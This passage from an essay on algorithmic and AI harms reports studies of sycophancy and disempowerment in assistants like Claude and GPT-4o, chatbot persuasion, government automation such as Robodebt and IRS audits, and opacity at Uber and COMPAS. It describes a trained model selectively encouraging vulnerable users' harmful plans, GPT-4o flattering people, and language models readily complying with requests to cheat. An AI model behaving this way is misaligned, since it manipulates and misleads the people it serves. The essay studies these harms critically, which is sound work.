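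The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit. Their model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and to encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Behaviour like this is hard to find by averaging over all users. Models trained on user feedback often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

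Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the original model from lying, but that model began to talk people out of travelling. Other language models played the users throughout, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies. Its results still mean that an operator can't assume the problem is harmless because it affects only a few users.

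OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Users soon noticed the flattery because it was so crude, but they might not have noticed a subtler version.

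### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. the person's value judgements are not authentically their own;
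3. the person's actions do not fit their values.

Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. This definition covers more than a loss of agency, since a person can effectively pursue a goal that someone else manipulated her into adopting.

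A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had another Claude model rate each conversation on whether it could distort the user's beliefs, and on how far the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, given to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

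The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, as did about 5% of those on health and on society. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An assistant can therefore look very safe on average because so much of its use is for programming.

Users more often brought Claude a suspicion to confirm, and built on its answer when it agreed emphatically, than took on a distorted belief that Claude had invented. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and seemed to send Claude's suggestions word for word. Some regretted messages that Claude had drafted, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". There were signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that a user had acted against their own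 values.

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising fastest around June 2025. That rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers could not identify its cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who gave ratings may have changed.

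Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. This may be because people don't know when their beliefs are distorted, but can see the consequences of, for example, sending a message that ends a relationship.

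Training models directly on these ratings could encourage disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies during training, using 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. That is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the scoring model wasn't preventing the problem.

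The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude made anyone's beliefs or decisions worse than they would have been without it. Someone who asks Claude whether the neighbours are spying on him might otherwise have found agreement on a web forum. The researchers saw each conversation separately and usually couldn't tell what the user did next, so they probably missed some harm. Their classifier also made mistakes, and Claude's users may differ from those of other assistants. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders don't have but also means the company was partly assessing its own product.

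### Political persuasion and sponsored advice

An operator can also set out to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make those claims less accurate.

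In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for particular candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

These are large effects for a single conversation, but the researchers recruited people to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would not do for long by choice. Persuasion also need not reduce a voter's agency. If she changes her mind because of accurate and relevant facts, she will probably approve of the change when she learns how it happened, though she has reason to reject it if the facts were false. The weak effect of personalisation suggests that what the operator trains and instructs a model to do matters more than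 the information it has about the voter.

Operators could use similar methods to sell things. Suppose a runner with sore knees asks an assistant which shoes to buy, and a shoe company has paid for the assistant to mention its brand. The assistant could recommend that brand for reasons that are all true and leave out a cheaper pair that would suit her better. A "sponsored" label helps on a page of search results because the runner can compare the advert with the results around it. In a conversation she may get only one recommendation, and she couldn't learn from the label what the assistant left out.

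An assistant's bias can also affect what people write when they use it to express their own views. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue, and the model shifted the opinions they expressed. They presumably thought they were getting help with their writing, so they had less reason to be on guard than someone who knows that a campaign is using a chatbot to win their vote.

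### When people choose to defer

Relying on an assistant's judgement can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues compare it with trusting a doctor, and say that deference is not in itself disempowerment. They also do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless a person needs that skill to see the world accurately or live by their values. A man who can never find the words for a letter of condolence may send an assistant's draft unchanged and mean every line. The study's classifier might flag this as handing over a personal message, even though he did what he wanted.

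A more favourable explanation of the high ratings is that some people want a clear answer from someone who seems to know, and are satisfied when they get it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. It would be paternalistic to make an assistant answer every request for advice with a question about the user's values.

There is stronger evidence that people take such advice than that it helps them. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily took an assistant's advice on personal matters but showed no lasting gain in well-being. They also cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that sycophantic assistants made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. Advice can be useful without making anyone happier, for instance by saving time on a letter. But a user who asks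 for help with a quarrel usually wants it to end, and an assistant that simply takes her side makes that less likely.

The people who told Claude "it wasn't me" had also chosen to defer to it. They asked for a message and sent what it wrote, and some regretted it at once. If the assistant had first asked what they wanted to say, it might have annoyed them, but they would have had a chance to notice that the words weren't theirs.

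## Delegating decisions to software

A woman who asks an assistant to write to her partner can read the message before she sends it, but delegated decisions are often harder to check. *Delegation* means having another person, body or machine make a decision on one's behalf. The party that delegates is the *principal*, and the party that acts for it is the *agent*. A house seller hires an estate agent because he knows the local market better than she does. That same knowledge gap means she can't easily tell whether he accepted a low offer just to close the sale quickly. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Public programmes involve a series of principal-agent relationships, and software is now often the agent in one of them.

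### From the voter to the official who signs

Suppose a party promises to stop benefit fraud, wins an election and passes a law that requires the welfare agency to recover overpayments. The agency hires a software firm, which trains a model to score claims. An official then signs a letter to each claimant whose claim gets a high score.

| Link | Discretion that passes on | Information lost on the way |
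|---|---|---|
| Voters to legislature | Which promises become law, and in what form | What voters think of any single promise, since each vote is for a whole programme |
| Legislature to agency | How to look for overpayments, and how much proof to require | Which harms legislators wanted to avoid when they chose the wording |
| Agency to vendor | How to turn the rules into code, and what to do where they are vague | Exceptions that experienced caseworkers know but never wrote down |
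| Vendor to model | Which combinations of facts raise a claimant's score | The purpose of the law, since the model has only past cases and a target |
| Model to official | Whether to act on the score | Anything in the claimant's circumstances that the score leaves out |

There are good reasons to delegate at each step. Legislators can't assess claims themselves, and *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) notes that agencies hold so much power because they can respond expertly as conditions change. That expertise is a weaker reason to delegate to an agency if the agency passes its decisions to software that its staff don't understand.

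*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that whoever sets a goal stays in control only if the goals further down the chain of delegation fit it closely enough. For example, a voter who wanted to catch fraudsters may get a model that finds claims resembling those that investigators once marked as wrong, most of which were honest mistakes. She would not have got what she voted for, even though nobody in the chain disobeyed instructions.

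### Where the public drops out of a firm's chain

A bank delegates decisions through a similar chain. Shareholders elect a board, the board gives managers a profit target, and the managers buy credit scores from a vendor. The vendor trains a model to predict missed repayments, and a loan officer tells the applicant the result.

When government software cuts a claimant's benefits, she is at both ends of the chain of delegation, because she can vote against that government. A loan applicant is only at the end of the bank's chain. She can influence the bank from outside, through the laws that bind banks or by borrowing elsewhere, but nobody in the chain acts on her behalf.

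Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that private decision-makers are sometimes agents of the public too, although imperfect ones that may put their own benefit first. This is hard to accept as a description of banks, since a manager would soon correct a loan officer who put the public ahead of profit. It is more convincing as a claim about what the law should demand of firms whose decisions people can't avoid.

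### Choosing what to predict

An operator that uses a predictive model has to choose what the model should predict. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to select many of the tax returns it audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this selection as partly a prediction about which taxpayers have underpaid and partly a policy decision about which kinds of underpayment to pursue.

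A study of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the study estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an estimate that 78% of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which reduces the tax of workers on low and moderate incomes and can give them a refund.

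An EITC claimant might underpay by claiming for a child who doesn't qualify, or by hiding business income. The main IRS programme for auditing these claimants looked for wrongly claimed credits. To see how targeting all unpaid tax would have compared, Elzayn and colleagues simulated auditing 1.45% of EITC returns under each target. They used audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show how much people underpaid whether or not anyone suspected them.

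| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Highest *predicted* wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest *actual* wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Highest *predicted* total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
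| Highest *actual* total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

Changing the target reversed which group was audited more, and the audits found more unpaid tax. The largest underpayments came mainly from people who hid so much business income that they looked poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about children were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that people can't claim for an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

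The IRS had reasons for its choice, since the federal budget office had named these credits as programmes at high risk of improper payments, and audits of business income cost more. The simulations can't reproduce the agency's confidential system exactly. But making the model more accurate wouldn't settle whether wrongly claiming a child matters more than hiding income worth the same amount. That depends on what the tax agency is for, which data scientists have no special authority to decide.

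The IRS has since acknowledged the disparity. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model, planned two pilots and cut the number of EITC audits, but had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. Managers told the inspectors that they aimed to select taxpayers solely on their risk of noncompliance, an aim that does not specify which kind of noncompliance.

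### Rules that programmers make

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* that automation bypasses this procedure. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes.

Suppose a regulation tells claimants to report a "substantial" rise in income "promptly". A computer can't apply those words, so a programmer sets thresholds of $50 and ten days. Everyone who reports a rise of $60 on the eleventh day is then in breach, although no legislator chose either number. A caseworker would also have to interpret the words, but her reading would affect only her own cases.

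*The Automated Administrative State* describes how programmers have written the wrong rules into public benefits systems, usually through mistakes or inattention, and how the software has then cut people's benefits without explanation. Agencies can also use software to change policy deliberately. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to assess the people it arrests. The agency reconfigured the tool, without a formal rule, so that it could no longer recommend release. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

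Agencies have always relied on internal manuals that nobody voted on, and inviting public comment on every line of code would be impractical. Citron's argument is much stronger for changes like the removal of "release", which alter outcomes for thousands of people at once.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015 and lasted until 2019, was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of what went wrong.

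The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people declared with the tax office's records. It used to select the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year. An officer then checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. Under Robodebt the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. The new process worked as follows:

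1. The software took the total pay that an employer had reported to the tax office.
2. It asked the recipient to explain online why this differed from what they had declared.
3. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, it spread the pay evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. Wherever the average for a fortnight was higher than the benefit rules allowed, it assumed an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

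Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She correctly declares an income of zero. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without giving the dates she worked. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, so it calculates that she failed to declare A$13,000 while on benefits.

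Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The software would calculate that she should have received A$450 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight of the period. Australian law set benefits by actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they earned little. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who analysed averaging for the Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

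The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The department had previously gathered evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it didn't, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many of the others had probably moved house or didn't understand what they had to do, and the software averaged their income anyway. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, which was 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

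Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials briefed ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and wrongly implied that the way payments were calculated would not change.

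After many newspaper stories about false debts, an in-house lawyer wrote in 2017 that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", without citing any law that allowed it. Senior officials gave this advice to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. When he asked for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers cited his report for years. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials did not have the draft finalised or act on it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had also rejected it.

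The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including the minister who had approved the scheme's development. Some of the information that did not get from the lawyers to Cabinet was therefore withheld deliberately.

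According to the broadcaster SBS, the scheme raised about 794,000 debts, totalling A$1.76 billion, against about 526,000 people. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging. The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims* reports that the Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The new settlement brought the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to RNZ (2025). That is more than the whole package was supposed to save.

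Software was only partly to blame. Averaging is simple enough to do by hand, and officials chose to use it despite their lawyers' doubts. Some recipients had in fact been overpaid. Automation added scale by removing the officer who used to check each file. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

### Asking for a result and leaving the method open

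Delegation can also spare people from having to choose a dishonest method themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent per point reported. They could therefore earn more by lying. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways:

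- About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule telling the machine what to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they trained the machine by choosing from three sets of example reports, two of which contained cheating.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

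The researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, because in this game the machine could raise profits only by misreporting. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did so whichever method they were offered, and their honesty rates were similar. The stakes were only a few cents, so the results are better evidence of how the form of an instruction changes behaviour than of how often managers cheat.

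In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to follow instructions, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

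Robodebt was closer to the condition with explicit rules, because someone had to specify income averaging. A department that told a modern system to maximise recovered debt might get an equally unlawful method that no official had written down.

### The official who signs

Governments often try to make such systems safe by requiring an official to approve each decision. The best-known problem with this is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly or despite evidence that it is wrong. Citron observed it even in hearings held to check decisions, where officers tended to presume that the computer was infallible.

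In 2022, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by giving faulty systems an appearance of safety. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and then get public approval for it. This would slow useful systems as well as bad ones, but in Australia it would have forced the department to explain what it planned to do about the 60% of people who hadn't responded in the pilots.

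The official may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person held responsible for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its designers.

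Language models make the official's job harder because they can write the whole decision, not just produce a score. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares officials who use them to Chinese emperors, who kept the right to decide while the courtiers who sorted and drafted their documents gained much of the real power. In the late Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Niu argues that officials similarly still sign decisions while software selects the evidence and writes the draft, because approving a polished draft takes much less work than going back to the records.

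Suppose an official has eight hours to approve 60 drafts, three of which contain errors, and a proper check takes 40 minutes. If she spends half the day checking six drafts chosen at random, she will find an average of 0.3 of the three errors, and she will have under four and a half minutes for each of the other 54 drafts. Even a conscientious official with no automation bias would approve most of the errors.

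Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024, and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures than one would expect from the growth of their AI industries. The data can't show whether these governments dealt with failures out of public view, as the theory predicts, or had fewer of them. The argument about how much work checking takes is more persuasive, and it suggests that agencies could help by giving officials fewer cases and recording which evidence the software left out.

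### The case for delegating

Human officials are often a poor alternative. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Software can at least apply the same rule to everyone, and its decisions aren't affected by tiredness or dislike of an applicant. However, a model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them.

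Investigators can rerun software's decisions with different priorities, which they can't do with the decisions of human tax inspectors. Elzayn and colleagues could simulate thousands of audit selections with a different target and see who would have been affected. A single rule in code also leaves a pattern that investigators can trace, while there may be no pattern to find when a thousand officials each misjudge a few cases.

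The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, plain explanations of how automated decisions work, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. It also suggested a public body to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. It did not recommend that the government give up automation. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

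Because software applies a rule consistently, a bad rule harms everyone it covers until somebody changes it, while a prejudiced caseworker harms only the people she deals with. People may not audit a rule even when they can, particularly if the operator keeps it secret. FedScoop reported the GAO's finding that some of the risk scores the IRS used to select audits varied by sex, and that the agency hadn't updated them since 2001.

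## Why the people affected cannot see the goal

A taxpayer who gets an audit letter knows that the IRS picked her return, but probably not that a risk score helped to pick it. *Opacity* is the condition in which affected people cannot find out that a system is acting on them, what it aims at, or why it decided as it did. Suppose a woman applies for a job and gets a polite rejection. She may not know:

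- *that a system acted at all*, because the email came from a named recruiter;
- *what it aims at*, which might be finding people who will do the job well, or people who will stay for years without asking for a rise;
- *how it works*, meaning which facts it uses and how much each one counts;
- *why it decided her case as it did*, which might come down to a two-year gap in her CV.

Personalisation makes it hard even to suspect that a system is acting. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) points out that front pages, campaign posters and shop windows used to give people some idea of what others were seeing, but personalised services don't.

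### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the technical expertise to understand them, and models that learn from data can be too large and complicated for anyone to follow.

| Source | That a system is acting | What it aims at | How it works | Why it decided this case |
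|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can hide it | Can hide it | Can hide it | Can hide it |
| Lack of expertise | Rarely hides it | Rarely hides it | Hides it from most people | Hides it from most people |
| Complexity of learned models | Doesn't hide it | Doesn't hide the objective | Can hide it even from the engineers | Can hide it even from the engineers |

X's published code is an example of how expertise matters. Anyone could read the weights, but many readers misunderstood what they multiplied.

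An operator can say what it built a model to do, even if the model's workings are too complicated to explain, because somebody had to write down the objective before training the model. Cofone and Strandburg add that operators choose how complicated their models are, and that a simpler model often performs almost as well.

People who know a system's objective still can't predict everything it will do. OpenAI knew it was rewarding thumbs-up ratings but didn't foresee how much its assistant would flatter people.

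### Would people cheat if they knew the rules?

Operators usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. New York City officials have used both arguments to avoid explaining the lottery that assigns children to schools. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers can be real, but argue that operators have reasons to exaggerate them.

By *gaming*, they mean making oneself look more eligible than one is. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

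1. The proxy is a loose enough substitute for what the operator wants to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change about themselves.
3. Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them more eligible.

One of their examples is a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for ten hours of volunteering, applicants can fake their devotion in a weekend. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, faking it would take about 2,600 hours of volunteering. Rules that are easy to game therefore tend to be poor anyway. There are exceptions, such as identifying a gang's members by who visits its hideout, which is very accurate until the members learn that the police are watching it.

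People can also use what they learn about a system to correct its mistakes. If a hiring system wrongly marks women down, a woman who removes signs of her sex from her CV makes the decision more accurate.

Cofone and Strandburg slightly overstate the case when they say that people can't game an objective, because only the designer can change it. People can still respond to an objective they know about. A business owner who learned that an audit programme looked mainly for wrongly claimed tax credits might feel safer hiding income. But the public would also learn of this priority and could object to it.

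### When a trade secret deserves protection

The usual argument for trade secrets is that firms won't invest in a better product if rivals can copy it at once. The argument doesn't apply when a public agency designs its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for the work. It is weak when an agency commissions a system, because the contract can cover the cost of development.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a firm develops a product at its own expense and sells it to many customers. But trade secrets normally have limits, because a rival can buy the product and take it apart, or invent the same thing independently. A rival can't easily take a credit score apart, because its results are scattered among thousands of applicants and only the lender knows who repaid. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the firm needs to recover its investment.

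Buyers also find it hard to judge how well a scoring system works, even after using it. If nobody outside the firm selling it can check the scores, secrecy may help the firm profit from a product that works badly.

### What a pattern of errors can reveal

Cofone and Strandburg base their test on the claim that private operators, like government agencies, act as agents of the public. They apply this claim to lenders, landlords and employers because laws against discrimination and unfair treatment require them to serve some public purposes as well as their own. The public sees the decisions but not how hard the operator tried to get them right.

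An operator in this position may work hard to prevent errors that bring blame and neglect errors that don't harm it. A court can expect headlines when a defendant it released commits another crime, but usually not when it jails someone needlessly. The operator also often controls what outsiders learn about the system.

Suppose two benefit agencies each use a screener on 1,000 applications, half of them from people entitled to £100 a week. Both screeners are 90% accurate.

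| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people wrongly refused | 50 | 98 |
| Other people wrongly approved | 50 | 2 |
| Total errors | 100 | 100 |
| Share of entitled people refused | 10% | 19.6% |
| People who receive the benefit | 500 | 404 |

Screener B costs its agency £9,600 a week less in benefits, and almost all its errors wrongly refuse people who should have been paid. Cofone and Strandburg argue that refusing food stamps to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than giving them to a family that doesn't. One would therefore expect a benefit screener that can't avoid errors to lean towards wrongful approvals.

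The pattern alone is enough reason to make the second agency explain itself and disclose more, though it doesn't prove that the agency is saving money at claimants' expense. Wrongful refusals might be much harder to prevent, or the law might demand strict proof. Publishing these numbers wouldn't help anyone cheat or copy the software.

Cofone and Strandburg would apply the same test to differences between groups. They are less suspicious of a system that makes few errors of either kind for every group, but they see little reason for keeping a system secret if it makes many errors of both kinds.

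They propose disclosure in stages:

1. Operators publish their error rates and how outcomes differ between groups. They could also publish the objective and the sources of their data at this stage.
2. If the figures look suspicious, the operator has to justify them.
3. If the justification fails, the operator discloses more, such as a fuller description of the model or parts of its code.
4. Where publishing details would cause real harm, the operator shows them only to an auditor, a regulator or a court.

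Counting the errors may be the hardest part. An agency can re-examine a random sample of benefit claims, but a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator that can't estimate its error rates has failed a minimum standard, and that outcomes for different groups can still be seen. These outcomes are weaker evidence than error rates, because groups can differ in ways that properly affect the decision. Auditors can also have interests of their own, especially if the operator pays them.

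### Uber's change to dynamic pay

Uber drivers in Britain used to be able to work out their pay, because fares depended on time and distance and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it across the country. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on place, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

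Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Drivers knew that software set their pay, but they could no longer see how much of each fare Uber kept.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained the figures another way, by working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers request the data companies hold about them. For this study, 258 drivers shared records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files with no link between payments and trips, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time.

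| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Amount Uber kept per hour that drivers spent on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but don't deduct fuel, insurance and other costs. The last row compares January 2020–February 2022 with March 2023–October 2024, and doesn't deduct Uber's other costs.

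Uber had said that its share was stable, and on average it was. But Uber now took more than half of some fares and lost money on others. Its share tended to be highest on expensive trips, so it could keep much more money in total without raising its average percentage. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported that Uber disputed the research. The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The volunteers had joined a scheme run by a campaigning organisation, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

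Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became unpredictable, but their evidence for this is mixed. They trained models on trips from one year and scored how well the models predicted pay in another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 failed completely to predict pay in 2023. But one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, close to the 0.89 of a model trained on 2023, so some of the older pay patterns seem to have lasted.

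Not knowing the rules can itself change what drivers do. One Uber driver described turning down two jobs, getting no new ones, and wondering whether the system was withholding offers from him. He felt pushed to accept the next job whether or not it suited him. Uber may have had no rule penalizing drivers who turned down jobs, but he had no way to check.

Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He said this would draw on drivers' preferences and behaviour. The phrase does not specify who benefits from the "right" price.

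### New rules on personalised prices and pay

In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers the average share of fares it took each week. Binns and colleagues found that Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares, a pattern that a weekly average can hide. A Colorado law goes further and makes platforms tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers the main factors their automated systems use and how much each matters. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

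Pricing rules mostly require sellers to disclose only that they use an automated system. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. A shopper who reads such a notice still doesn't know whether she got a discount or paid extra, or what the seller was trying to achieve.

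### A sentence and a secret score

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a report that rated him a high risk to the community, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending*.

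The rating came from COMPAS, software that compares a defendant's information with data on similar people to predict whether he will reoffend. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (2016) describes a test of 137 questions on subjects such as criminal history, work, education, social life and beliefs. The developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the software turned the answers into a score.

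Loomis knew that the court had used a score and knew what the score predicted. But he argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedures, because he couldn't challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected that the software took his sex into account.

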